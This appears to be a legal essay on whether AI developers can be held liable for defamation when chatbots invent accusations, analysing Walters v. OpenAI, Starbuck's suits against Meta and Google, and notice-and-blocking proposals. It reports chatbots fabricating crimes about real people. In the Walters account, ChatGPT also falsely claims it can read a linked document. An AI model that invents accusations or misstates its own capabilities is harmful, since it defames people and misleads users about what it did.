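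The engineers who trained the model come closest to having written the sentence about Lemley, because they chose the training text and method that produced it. But they made those choices long before the user asked the question, and training a model does not involve reading what it will later write about him. According to Henderson and colleagues, courts have generally required knowledge of a particular factual claim, or willful blindness toward it. An engineer who deliberately trained a model to accuse somebody would have that knowledge. So might one who had seen the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, including false accusations. An engineer who read the trade-secrets story in a tester's log and released the model unchanged would be in much the same position as an editor who has read the copy.

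Safety staff decide, for example, whether the model should refuse questions about a named person's crimes. Their job is similar to that of the Times employees with the booklet, but those employees compared the advertisement with the standards and formed a view of it. Safety staff write the standards, and software applies them to answers the staff never see. A weak rule may be careless, but the person who wrote it need not have had any opinion about Lemley.

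Lawyers who handle complaints are most likely to know about a specific falsehood, because its victim may have written to tell them. It is less clear that they are responsible for the publication. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the suit, noting a "dearth of caselaw" on how the responsibility requirement applies to an alleged AI defamer. The judge was not convinced that Google's legal department fell outside the responsible group, since creating and managing AI tools is a team effort.

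An in-house lawyer might receive Lemley's letter, believe it and file it away. The lawyer would then know that the accusation is false but have no control over the model's answers, while the engineers who control them would know nothing about the letter. If the court requires one person to have both the knowledge and the control, Lemley loses, but if it accepts that the company made the lawyer responsible by giving the legal department the job of handling such complaints, he has a case. *Dongguk* doesn't settle the point, because the judges never decided whether Carney was responsible for what the press office told reporters.

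Executives have the most authority over a release but usually know the least about any single answer. They approve a product with only general knowledge of its faults. The allegation about Oath's chief executive did not help Page, who still had to plead that the writers acted with malice. In *Sullivan*, the Times's Secretary, a corporate officer, said after publication that he thought the advertisement was "substantially correct" apart from the claim about the padlocked dining hall, and the justices found that this was not evidence of malice at the time of publication. An executive's knowledge would count if she learned of a particular accusation and decided to do nothing about it, since that is the kind of decision an editor makes.

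### Can the model take the employee's place?

Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, an employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. The Supreme Court applied it to a newspaper in 1974, in a case about a feature written by one of its reporters. The doctrine is compatible with the bring-home requirement because it applies only after the plaintiff has proved that a human being acted with actual malice. The company is then liable even if its managers were innocent.

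Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would extend this liability to software. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, he argues that companies answer for their employees because they control them, benefit from their work and are best placed to correct them, and that all three reasons apply to algorithms too. If the law treated an algorithm's actions as the company's own, the existing framework of corporate liability would apply.

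That argument is persuasive about conduct, because a firm that profits from a chatbot and can retrain it can't easily claim to be a bystander when the chatbot accuses somebody of a crime. But in a public figure's libel suit, the employee supplies a state of mind as well as an act. A model could supply only the act unless a court also accepted that software can know or doubt something.

Even then, the model might count as an independent contractor rather than an employee. The majority in *Page* cited decisions holding that the Village Voice and Rolling Stone were not liable for the actual malice of independent contractors. A developer that runs its own model looks rather like an employer, but a company that rents somebody else's model for its website might argue that it bought the text as a magazine buys an article from a freelancer.

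### Adding up what different people know

Some courts combine the knowledge of several employees. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. On this view, a company that splits a task into small pieces should not escape liability just because nobody saw the whole.

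Judges in defamation cases have been unreceptive to the idea of collective knowledge. Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, sued the Times in 2017 over an editorial, and her complaint did not identify any individual who had acted with actual malice. In *Palin v. New York Times Company* (2017), the trial judge called this theory "a kind of collective knowledge unrecognized by the law in this area". An appeals court revived her suit two years later, but it too focused on one person, James Bennet, whom the Times had identified as the editorial's author. The dissenting judge in *Page* relied on a 1984 ruling that a plaintiff can prove a press defendant's malice from the acts of all its employees. The majority replied that the Supreme Court case behind that ruling established only that employers are liable for what their employees do.

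The resistance to combining employees' knowledge makes sense because actual malice is meant to catch publishing despite one's own doubts. Suppose one reporter prints a mistake in good faith while another has notes that contradict it. The paper's failure to pass the information along is ordinary negligence, but if a court combined the two reporters' knowledge, it would find that the paper "knew" the statement was false. A large newsroom with a full archive would then face a greater risk of liability than a small one that kept no records, and *Sullivan* itself would probably have gone the other way.

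Pooling would also help fewer AI plaintiffs than one might expect, because it makes a real difference mainly when somebody in the company has already heard about the defamatory sentence, as the lawyer in the earlier example had. Suppose a tester knows that the model tends to accuse academics of whatever they write about, a data engineer knows that the training text includes Lemley's articles, and a colleague who once studied under him knows that no court has ever found against him. Together they could work out that the trade-secrets sentence would be false if the model ever wrote it, but none of them knows that it has.

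### Extending the company's mind to its software

Diamantis expects the search for a guilty employee to become less useful everywhere. In a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), he pointed out that automated systems already decide which loans to approve, how high to set prices and when to trade stock. The law still equates corporate misconduct with employee misconduct, so it can't reach a decision once a program makes it instead of a person.

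To close that gap, Diamantis, in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, applies the extended mind thesis from philosophy to companies. The thesis holds that a mind includes any system that gives thought enough help, for example with remembering or deciding, so a person's mind can include a rolodex or a calculator. A corporation's mind would then include the algorithms it increasingly thinks with. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, develops the same idea into formal measures of what a company knows.

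If a company's mind includes aids to memory such as a rolodex, it also includes the company's files. The Times would then have known how many times the police had arrested Martin Luther King, and the advertisement would have been a knowing falsehood. That is a problem for libel law. Diamantis could answer that the files assisted no thought because nobody consulted them, whereas a chatbot composes the statement itself. That distinction is fair, and it would make the model's internal workings part of the developer's mind. The plaintiff would still need to find knowledge or doubt in them.

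The theory therefore requires courts to depart from *Sullivan*, which they have little freedom to do. For many civil wrongs, state judges or legislators can redefine what it means for a company to know something. But the definition of actual malice for public figures comes from the First Amendment, and only the U.S. Supreme Court can loosen it.

### The programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a contract case, Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when software acts without supervision. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side left the program without reliable market prices, so it used a default price its programmer had written in and sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued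 that the trades rested on a mistake, which could undo them only if B2C2 had known about it. But programs had made the contracts, and no human at either company had looked at the prices.

The majority considered what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had included the default price in case market data failed, and the judges found that he had not expected it to catch anybody trading by mistake. B2C2 won on that point. Jonathan Mance, a British judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the prices.

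The majority's method is close to the bring-home requirement, since both trace a machine's act to a person and depend on what that person knew. It would usually protect an AI developer, for much the same reason that it helped B2C2. But it fits language models less well than it fit the trading program. The majority stressed that the program was deterministic, meaning that it always did the same thing with the same input, so everything it did followed from the programmer's instructions. The sentence about Lemley does not follow in this way from any instruction that someone at OpenAI wrote.

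The period the majority chose could help a plaintiff, though. If a model gives the same false answer in March and June, that is two publications. An engineer who reads a report of the March answer and leaves the model alone knows of the falsehood by June, even though she did not when she trained the model. An American court could adopt that reasoning without changing *Sullivan*, because the plaintiff would still have to show that a responsible person had actual knowledge at the time of publication. Mance's test would not fit, because *St. Amant* rules out judging a speaker by what a reasonable person would have thought.

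### How design choices create knowledge

Most developers train their models further on human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers or write better ones. Henderson and colleagues point out that this may both reduce the number of false accusations and increase the company's legal exposure. Staff who correct a model see what it gets wrong, and a plaintiff can use their work to argue that the company knew what sort of harm the model could do. The company therefore has an incentive not to look for the model's errors, like a developer worried about evidence from its own probes.

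Henderson and colleagues suggest borrowing from a less familiar part of Section 230, which protects online services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Read broadly, it would keep a developer's efforts to remove false statements from increasing its liability. The incentive would also weaken if courts took a wider view of willful blindness, but Henderson and colleagues regard that as unsettled.

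*Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Tenzer, 2023) is more hopeful for plaintiffs. Tenzer wrote it when Walters's was the only chatbot case, and argued that defamation claims remain viable because humans and companies create and curate AI systems and people repeat their false output. Tenzer also argued that AI does little to disrupt proof of the tort. *Sullivan* doesn't rule this out, since the responsible person could be someone who curates training data. For a private figure, careless curation might be enough. A public figure would have to show that the curator doubted the particular statement, which would be hard because curators work with data in bulk. Tenzer's optimism therefore seems much more justified for private plaintiffs.

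### Proposals to move or replace the test

Henderson and colleagues think the law should drop state-of-mind requirements for defamation by AI. A court would instead ask whether the developer had used standard practices to reduce the risk of false statements, and a developer that had would be safe from suit. Such practices might include using human feedback, keeping purely generative models out of search engines, and correcting persistent errors after a complaint. They do not want strict liability, which they fear would shut down the industry.

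They describe this as a modified negligence standard. For public figures it would replace actual malice, a change only the Supreme Court could allow. Henderson and colleagues argue that the constitutional limits on defamation exist to encourage robust debate and seem less applicable to AI systems, which have no state of mind. But they also think courts are unlikely to deny AI output First Amendment protection altogether. If the output keeps some protection, the Court would need a reason to withdraw the actual malice requirement in particular.

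*Defamation by AI* (2026), a preprint posted in June, proposes a more cautious idea called *redistributed* actual malice, which is meant to keep *Sullivan*'s protections while moving the inquiry from the algorithm to the people around it. Developers would face heightened liability once they were notified of a specific false output. Deployers, the firms that put a model into their own products, would have to meet a negligence standard that varied with context. End-users would face the traditional actual malice test, adapted to the known risk of hallucination.

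The rule for developers could fit the Constitution if the notice reached somebody responsible for the model's output. If heightened liability began when the company's mailroom signed for a letter, the rule would attribute knowledge to the company as a whole, which courts refused to do on the basis of the Times's files. The rule for deployers is harder to reconcile with *Sullivan*. If a news site's rented chatbot falsely told a reader that a senator took bribes, the senator could not win by showing only that the site took too little care in choosing or setting up the chatbot, unless the court first held that the actual malice rule does not apply to the chatbot.

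## Is it reckless to offer a system that is known to invent things?

Mark Walters's lawyer, John Monroe, argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT makes up facts and offered it to the public anyway. He did not try to find an employee who knew about the sentence on embezzlement. If knowing that ChatGPT makes up facts amounted to actual malice, a responsible person would be easy to find, because practically everybody at OpenAI knew it. Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, rejected the argument when she ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025. Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, calls her order the first known American decision on defamation by AI with thorough reasoning. It is a trial court order, so it does not bind other judges.

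### Ninety minutes with ChatGPT

On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation sued Bob Ferguson, then the attorney general of Washington state, over his office's investigations into the group. Frederick Riehl, a foundation board member who also edited the gun-rights news site AmmoLand.com, received the press release about the suit that day. He had been a friend of Walters for more than a decade. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs what Riehl did next from the chat logs and his deposition.

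Riehl first pasted passages of the real complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat, pasted only a link to the complaint and asked for a list of the accusations against the defendant. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When Riehl pasted the link again, it apologized and summarized a lawsuit about an unnamed treasurer who had embezzled the foundation's money. He asked once more whether it could read the link, and this time it said yes and named the treasurer as Mark Walters. After further requests, it produced a paragraph about Walters and eventually the full text of a nonexistent complaint in which Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's founder, accused Walters of fraud and of manipulating financial records.

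OpenAI had warned Riehl several times. He had accepted its terms of use in January and again that day, when he bought a subscription. The terms stated that output might not accurately reflect real people, places or facts. A line under the text box also said that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had received "flat-out fictional" answers before.

Riehl looked online for the accusations and found nothing. The case number in the invented complaint belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked about news reports, the output gave a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, long before the lawsuit. He then called Gottlieb, who told him that the story was "completely made up, crazy, never happened". These checks took about ninety minutes. Riehl published nothing. The next day, he and Walters entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error. Walters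 sued a month later without having asked OpenAI for a correction.

The two sides disagreed about what Riehl believed before he reached Gottlieb. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he "knew something was off" right away. Monroe (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoted him calling the output "very convincing" and admitting that he was by then "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". Riehl also testified that he had not believed the message about internet access because later output implied the opposite. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that he had at one point wondered whether ChatGPT had found another lawsuit in nonpublic files.

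### A reader who should have known better

Cason gave three reasons for her decision, each sufficient by itself (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). The first was that the output was not defamatory, which did not depend on anyone's state of mind at OpenAI. In Georgia, words are defamatory only if a reasonable reader could take them to describe actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason considered a reader in Riehl's position, who had the real complaint, knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, and had just learned that it could not open the link and that its information stopped before the lawsuit began. She allowed this reader "time for reflection", a phrase Quinn Emanuel quotes from the order, and concluded that he would not have believed the output without checking it. She also found that Riehl himself had not believed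 it.

The second finding is more doubtful. A judge deciding a motion for summary judgment has to view the evidence in the plaintiff's favour, and Monroe had listed dozens of passages from the deposition in which Riehl treated the accusation as plausible. A jury might have found them persuasive. But the finding about the reasonable reader doesn't depend on what Riehl believed, and it was enough for OpenAI to win.

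This first ground seems unlikely to protect developers in most later cases. Many chatbots now search the web, so their users don't get a message that the link is unreadable, and few users are friends of the person accused. The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that Google's AI summaries showed the general public a claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The summaries listed sources that did not support the claim, and customers cancelled contracts. A court could accept everything Cason wrote about Riehl and still find that those customers reasonably took the statement as fact.

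### Why releasing ChatGPT was not negligent

Cason classified Walters as a limited-purpose public figure, so she could have addressed only actual malice. She also decided the negligence question, which makes the order relevant to private plaintiffs.

In a Georgia libel case, negligence means failing to use the skill and experience that members of the defendant's profession normally exercise. A plaintiff would ordinarily call an expert to describe that standard, but Walters called none. OpenAI's expert, Christopher White, testified that all the major models can hallucinate and that no developer could feasibly check answers for accuracy as a model produces them. He also said OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination, partly by training on human feedback. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes Cason's conclusion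 that the company had taken reasonable care, based on its "industry-leading efforts" against hallucination and its repeated warnings to users.

Walters also argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make mistakes. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every mistaken answer "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". Cason added that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows that it can make a mistake.

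She had support on this point from people who otherwise had little sympathy for OpenAI's defence. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, wrote to the court on behalf of a clinic at New York University's law school that supported neither party. They noted that many computer scientists think developers can reduce hallucination but never eliminate it, so if releasing a model with some risk of hallucination were negligent, releasing any model would be. They suggested instead borrowing a test from product liability law, under which the plaintiff must identify a *reasonable alternative design*, a specific change that was feasible and marketable at the time and would have made the product safer. Walters would have had to name a change OpenAI could have made in training ChatGPT that would have prevented the output about him. For the period after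 release, they would ask whether the company had supervised its system as an employer supervises staff, for example by updating its filters.

The law firm Benesch describes Cason as unwilling to penalise a company for a problem it was actively trying to solve. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that a market leader more or less sets the industry standard, so OpenAI will nearly always meet it, while a smaller company with fewer resources may not. It is also unclear how well White's evidence would have held up, because Walters offered no expert to contradict him.

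### Why there was no actual malice

According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), Cason found that Walters had not shown how any employee could have known that Riehl was likely to get a false answer. To prove actual malice, Walters had to show awareness that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false, not just that the system could make mistakes.

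This follows from *St. Amant* and *Garrison*, where the doubt had to concern the speaker's accusation. Cason's other reason is weaker. She thought White's unrebutted account of OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations and warn users also ruled out actual malice. But those efforts are mainly evidence of care, and actual malice does not depend on care. A company that spends heavily on accuracy might still have an engineer who knows that one answer is false and leaves it up, while a careless company might know nothing about any answer. The efforts are still some circumstantial evidence that OpenAI was not indifferent to the truth. If Goldman is right that the order implies that steps against hallucination always negate actual malice, the order goes too far.

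Cason applied the actual malice rule to a chatbot's output much as she would have applied it to a newspaper story. Eugene Volokh would agree on this point. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he argues that the output deserves as much First Amendment protection as the New York Times does, even though a program isn't expressing itself.

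### No damages

The third ground would have ended the case even if Walters had proved everything else. He testified that he was not claiming any harm, and he had told friends that the suit had brought him "massive incredible national media attention". In Georgia a libel plaintiff who wants punitive damages must first ask for a correction, and he hadn't done that. Monroe answered that the request would have been futile because Riehl already knew the truth and nobody could retract a message in a finished chat.

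Walters still claimed presumed damages, which a court can award without proof of loss when a statement accuses someone of a crime. Cason held that his admission had rebutted any presumption. She added that he would have had to prove actual malice anyway, because the statement concerned a publicly filed lawsuit, a matter of public concern. Monroe had argued that a falsehood sent to a single reader was a private affair, citing a U.S. Supreme Court case about a credit report sent to five subscribers.

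### The gossip and the machine

OpenAI relied on its warnings throughout the case, and Monroe tried to use them as proof of fault. He wrote that the company was operating "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". A person who says that admits to having doubts. Monroe also cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

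Walters's complaint had put the point more aggressively. In a passage that Volokh reproduced at Reason, it alleged that Riehl had questioned OpenAI about the accuracy of its statements, and that OpenAI had insisted they were accurate without trying to verify them. This treats questioning ChatGPT as questioning OpenAI. The allegation would be damaging if Riehl had spoken to a press officer, but nobody at OpenAI was reading his questions.

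OpenAI answered that there was no evidence anyone on its staff had known about the output, and that its warnings showed care for the truth, the opposite of recklessness. It added in a footnote that a plaintiff was "highly unlikely" ever to prove actual malice over a computer's output. Monroe paraphrased this position as a claim that the company may unleash a machine that creates lies because no person is involved. He pointed out that people had handled everything in the newspaper that Sullivan sued, including the advertisements.

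Monroe's objection to the consequence is fair, but the comparison with a gossip doesn't quite fit. A gossip doubts the particular rumour he repeats, whereas OpenAI's warning covers every answer, including the accurate summary Riehl had received a few minutes earlier. If the warning proved serious doubts about the embezzlement sentence, it would also prove them about that summary. Newspaper editors know from the corrections they run that some of tomorrow's stories will contain errors, but nobody infers that they doubt each story.

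A better comparison for Walters is an editor who knows that one of her reporters makes things up. If she prints his next accusation without checking it, she can't plausibly claim that she had no doubts. Her knowledge concerns the reporter and not the story, but *St. Amant* allows a jury to consider such reasons for distrusting a source. It becomes doubt about a particular statement when she reads the copy and decides to print it. Nobody at OpenAI decides whether to publish a particular sentence. The staff decide once, when they release the model, and that decision covers an enormous number of sentences that do not exist yet.

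Musser and colleagues describe a case where general knowledge at that stage might be enough. In 2022 a computer scientist trained a language model on posts from 4chan, a site notorious for false stories about Hillary Clinton and other prominent people, and had it write 15,000 new posts. Musser and colleagues argue that a developer who chose that training text while aware of the false stories could have acted with actual malice toward Clinton, even without having seen any of the model's posts. That developer would have known about a particular kind of lie about a particular person, whereas OpenAI had no comparable knowledge about Walters.

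### What a general warning can do

Volokh argues at Reason that a company can't avoid libel claims by warning users that its output may be wrong. Users may waive their own rights when they accept the terms, but they can't waive the rights of the people the output defames. A statement that comes with a warning is also still an assertion. Courts have long allowed suits over damaging statements that were clearly open to doubt, and a notice that it sometimes prints inaccurate information wouldn't protect a newspaper that called a named man a child molester. He makes an exception for disclaimers that actually label a text as fiction, parody or a hypothetical.

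Musser and colleagues cite a Georgia case in which a speaker denied accusing the plaintiffs of an atrocious act, and the court held that the plain meaning of his words outweighed the denial. They would treat OpenAI's warnings as one part of the context, alongside its advertising of GPT-4 for "greater accuracy". The context also includes ChatGPT's own output, which first contained a disclaimer that it could not read the link and then the sentence "Yes, I can read the document you provided". A user might reasonably have thought that the limitation no longer applied.

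OpenAI cited several decisions in which cautious wording had defeated a libel claim. Monroe replied that each concerned an opinion, a prediction or advice, such as a consumer group's suggestion to be careful with a charity. ChatGPT's output, by contrast, presented the embezzlement as fact, with the warning elsewhere on the page. Monroe's reading of those cases seems right to me, and courts have good reason to be wary of extending them. As Goldman notes, a rule that generic warnings suffice would end this kind of litigation.

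Cason's order doesn't create such a rule, or at least need not be read that way. She relied on the general warnings together with the red flags in Riehl's chat. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) likewise pairs the disclaimers with Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output. Volokh's newspaper reader has no such red flags.

Volokh has also considered a more principled way to protect developers. Many states shield people who report suspected child abuse in good faith, because officials understand that such reports need investigating. A similar privilege could cover anyone who supplies information in good faith to a recipient who understands that it is preliminary. According to John Goldberg of Harvard, who reviewed Volokh's work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Volokh rejects this idea because people often won't treat a chatbot's answer as cautiously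 as officials treat an uncorroborated report. Goldberg is mostly persuaded. In the passage that Volokh reproduces in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Goldberg agrees that AI companies are much more exposed to defamation suits than traditional platforms, but he finds the prospects "in some ways less grim" than Volokh does.

### A hypothetical: how often is "probably"?

Cason separated possible error from probable falsity, and the difference is partly numerical. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers about named people and 2,000 of those answers contain an invented accusation.

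| Group of answers | Number | With an invented accusation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers about named people | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| Answers that accuse someone of something | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Accusations against well-known people | 8,500 | 800 | about 9% |
| Accusations against little-known people | 1,500 | 1,200 | 80% |

The first row, which the company would prefer, is the least relevant. It includes 990,000 answers that accuse nobody, and a chatbot's accuracy about birthdays and job titles is a poor reason to believe it about a bribe. A libel suit concerns an accusation, so the lowest sensible starting point is a 20% chance that the accusation is invented. Somebody who knew only that figure would think any given accusation probably true, which does not meet the *Garrison* test of a high degree of awareness of probable falsity. A jury might still think that a 20%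 chance of inventing a crime amounts to "serious doubts".

The 80% figure would satisfy either test if a responsible person knew it. But most people in that row are private figures, who usually need to prove only negligence. Senators and film stars mostly belong in the 9% row, because the model was trained on a great deal of text about them. So the statistics are least helpful to the plaintiffs who have to prove actual malice. Someone like Walters, who is well known among gun-rights supporters but obscure elsewhere, could fall into either row.

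A plaintiff could narrow the group of outputs further. The version of ChatGPT that Riehl used could not open links, so any detailed summary of a linked document was a guess, and accusations in such summaries must have been false nearly every time. An engineer who knew that the model sometimes summarised links it could not open would have had strong reason to distrust those accusations before Riehl used it. Monroe did not make this argument. It might have met Cason's demand for evidence that somebody could have known the output "would probably be false", although he would still have had to identify such an engineer.

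Narrowing the group far enough leaves a single sentence, which is either true or false. Actual malice offers a way to stop earlier because it depends on what the responsible people actually thought, so the relevant figure is the one they had in mind. If nobody compared accusations against famous people with those against obscure people, then nobody was aware of the 80%, however easily they could have found it.

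So it matters a good deal that nobody measured the share. Checking a random sample of 200 accusations from the last row, at fifteen minutes each, would take only fifty hours and estimate the true share to within about six percentage points. For a private plaintiff, the failure to check could be good evidence of negligence. For a public figure it proves little by itself, because *St. Amant* protects a speaker who never wondered whether the statement was true. That would change if staff suspected the answer and cancelled the test to avoid seeing it, which would resemble the newspaper's conduct in *Harte-Hanks*.

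### What developers have measured

Published error rates measure different things, and few measure accusations. In the Walters case, Musser and colleagues cited a study that found fabricated references in 55% of GPT-3.5's outputs and 18% of GPT-4's. Both models are long out of date.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model on its AA-Omniscience test. A lawyer would be wrong to tell a jury that a rate of 60% means that 60% of the model's answers are false.

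The rate measures how often a model guessed instead of declining on the questions it failed to answer correctly. A model that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and guesses wrongly on 60 of the other 100 has a rate of 60%, but only 6% of its responses are false. A second model that gets 300 right and guesses wrongly on 70 of the other 700 has a rate of 10%, yet 7% of its responses are false. Excluding refusals, about 6% of the first model's answers are false and about 19% of the second's.

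OpenAI has tested its models on PersonQA, a set of questions about real people. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models released in April 2025, it reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. These rates are much closer to what a libel plaintiff needs, and they were measured by OpenAI's own staff, who can't claim they never considered the problem. But PersonQA covers publicly available facts about people in general, so the rates include errors that aren't defamatory, such as a wrong birthplace. Invented crimes are not counted separately.

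Comparisons between models may be more useful for proving negligence, since Cason gave OpenAI credit for leading its industry. An expert for a private plaintiff could run the same test on the defendant's model and its rivals. If the defendant's model guessed far more often on questions it couldn't answer, the expert could ask why. The defendant could reply that a model that declines more often may also withhold correct answers. The plaintiff would then have to show that the more cautious design was practical when the defendant released its model, and that it would have prevented the accusation.

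## What changes once the company has been told?

A company can know that its chatbot sometimes invents accusations without having any opinion about a particular one. That can change when the company receives a notice, a message telling it that its system is making a specific false statement about a person. An employee reads the notice and learns why the statement is false. If the chatbot then repeats the statement to another user, the company can no longer argue, as OpenAI did against Walters, that nobody on its staff was aware of it.

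### Volokh's notice theory

Eugene Volokh made this argument in a 2023 post on The Volokh Conspiracy about a man he calls R.R. A chatbot had invented a federal prosecution of R.R., with quotations attributed to named publications. Volokh supposes that R.R. tells the company the quotations don't appear in those publications and no record of a prosecution exists. An employee could check this by searching Google and the news database Lexis/Nexis, and the company would then know that the accusation was probably false. Volokh argues that if the company didn't act fairly promptly and the program kept producing the accusation, the company would be publishing it with knowledge or recklessness.

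Volokh thinks the company could leave the model unchanged and add a filter that checks each answer against a table of known falsehoods before the user sees it. The company would add a line to the table whenever someone sent a justified complaint. He calls this "notice-and-blocking" and compares it loosely to the takedown notices that copyright owners send to websites. The filter would miss some rewordings and block some innocent sentences, but the company would only have to take reasonable steps to be safe from a claim of knowing falsehood. A company that said blocking was impossible would have to prove it, and Volokh is sceptical, since developers boast of models that score near the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam.

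Volokh's best precedent is *Harte-Hanks*, where Connaughton had given the newspaper tapes that supported his side and nobody there listened to them. Volokh answers the objection that no employee wrote the accusation by comparing the developer to a bookseller, who doesn't write the books but becomes liable for a libel in one of them once he knows or has reason to know about it. The comparison fits *Sullivan* rather well, because Brennan relied there on a case holding that a bookseller could not be punished for a book whose contents he did not know. A bookseller loses that excuse when a customer shows him the page. "Reason to know" is not enough in a public figure's suit, though, because *St. Amant* requires actual doubts. Volokh also cites decisions that hold property owners liable for defamatory writing they leave on their walls after a complaint, and acknowledges a 1970 Ohio decision that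 went the other way.

How much a notice proves depends on what it contains. Guilty people also deny accusations, and the press lawyers' handbook by Kimrey and colleagues lists the plaintiff's own denial among the things that do not establish actual malice. Volokh partly agrees, and would not make the company investigate who is right when a chatbot accurately repeats an accusation from a credible source and the accused person disputes it. R.R.'s complaint is stronger than a denial because the company can confirm it without relying on his word.

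### Which answers the notice affects

Courts judge actual malice at the moment of publication, so a letter that arrives on Tuesday doesn't affect whether Monday's answer was published with malice. For a newspaper, this often means that a complaint made after publication comes too late to prove malice. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by the basketball player Scottie Pippen, after several news organizations wrongly reported that he was bankrupt. Pippen argued that they had shown malice by leaving the stories online after he complained. The judges held that, under Illinois law, keeping a web page up does not publish it again, so his complaint came too late.

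A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a false answer about Pippen on Friday is much more like a second edition of Monday's answer than like an old web page that somebody opens. A developer could reply that it acted only once, when it released the model, but on that view no complaint could ever matter. That argument is stronger when a search engine stores one AI summary and shows it to everybody who types the same query, because the stored summary resembles a web page.

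Courts disagree about what a refusal to retract proves. The Times did not retract when Sullivan demanded it, although it later did so for Alabama's governor. The Supreme Court found this inadequate as evidence of malice because the newspaper had reasonably doubted that the advertisement referred to Sullivan and had asked him to explain why he thought it did. The justices left open whether a refusal could ever be such evidence. In 2023 a Delaware court allowed an inference of malice from a refusal to retract, in the suit that Dominion, a maker of voting machines, brought against Fox News.

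An editor who won't correct an obvious error probably never cared whether the story was true. The same inference makes little sense for an AI system's first hallucination, because nobody at the company had any attitude toward the sentence before the complaint came in. Refusing to fix the system after the complaint is better evidence of the company's fault for later answers.

### Starbuck and Meta

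Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has sued two AI developers. His first suit comes close to the facts Volokh imagined. According to his complaint in *Robert Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an X user replied to him on August 5, 2024 with a screenshot in which Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, placed him at the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, although he was in Tennessee at the time. On the day of the reply, he tagged Meta's chief executive and several other managers in a post, and his lawyer wrote to the chief legal officer, enclosing screenshots and explaining each error.

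On August 8, an outside lawyer for Meta replied that an investigation was under way. At about the same time, Starbuck alleges, Meta AI told a colleague of his and the president of a Washington think tank that he had entered the Capitol and filmed inside it. A reply to his lawyer's letter, sent from a Facebook support address on August 9, suggested that Starbuck contact whoever had posted the content.

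These allegations include what a notice theory needs, a letter that identifies the falsehood and known people who received the falsehood afterwards. The first few days after the letter are a problem, because whoever read it knew that the accusation was false but did not know on August 8 that the chatbot was about to repeat it to the think tank's president. Volokh's allowance for a company that acts "fairly promptly" is sensible, because somebody who is working on a fix is hardly disregarding the truth. However, *Sullivan* does not mention a grace period, and no court has said how long one should last. Starbuck filed the suit in April 2025 and settled with Meta that August.

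### Twenty-two statements by Google's models

Starbuck sued Google in Delaware on October 22, 2025, for $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The dispute began in December 2023, when he found that Bard, Google's first public chatbot, was describing him as an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer and would write arguments for executing him. He complained on X on December 13, tagging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. An employee who knew two of Bard's engineers contacted him the same day to ask for details.

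Google merged Bard into its newer Gemini product on February 8, 2024. Two weeks later Starbuck posted again, this time also tagging a senior director for Bard, who then began following him on X. On February 24 the employee wrote that she had tried to help and had just resigned. Starbuck's lawyers sent Google formal letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

The 22 statements Starbuck sued over date from August 14 to October 17, 2025. Four place him at the Capitol riot, and nine concern sexual misconduct, including the rape of a minor. The rest include accusations of stalking, a false claim of military service and, in the last one, shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true. Most of the 22 came from Google's Gemma and Gemini models, and statements by Bard are only background to the suit. However, Google's spokesman said on the day of the filing that the claims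 mostly concerned Bard errors that Google had addressed in 2023, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also describes the case as about Bard.

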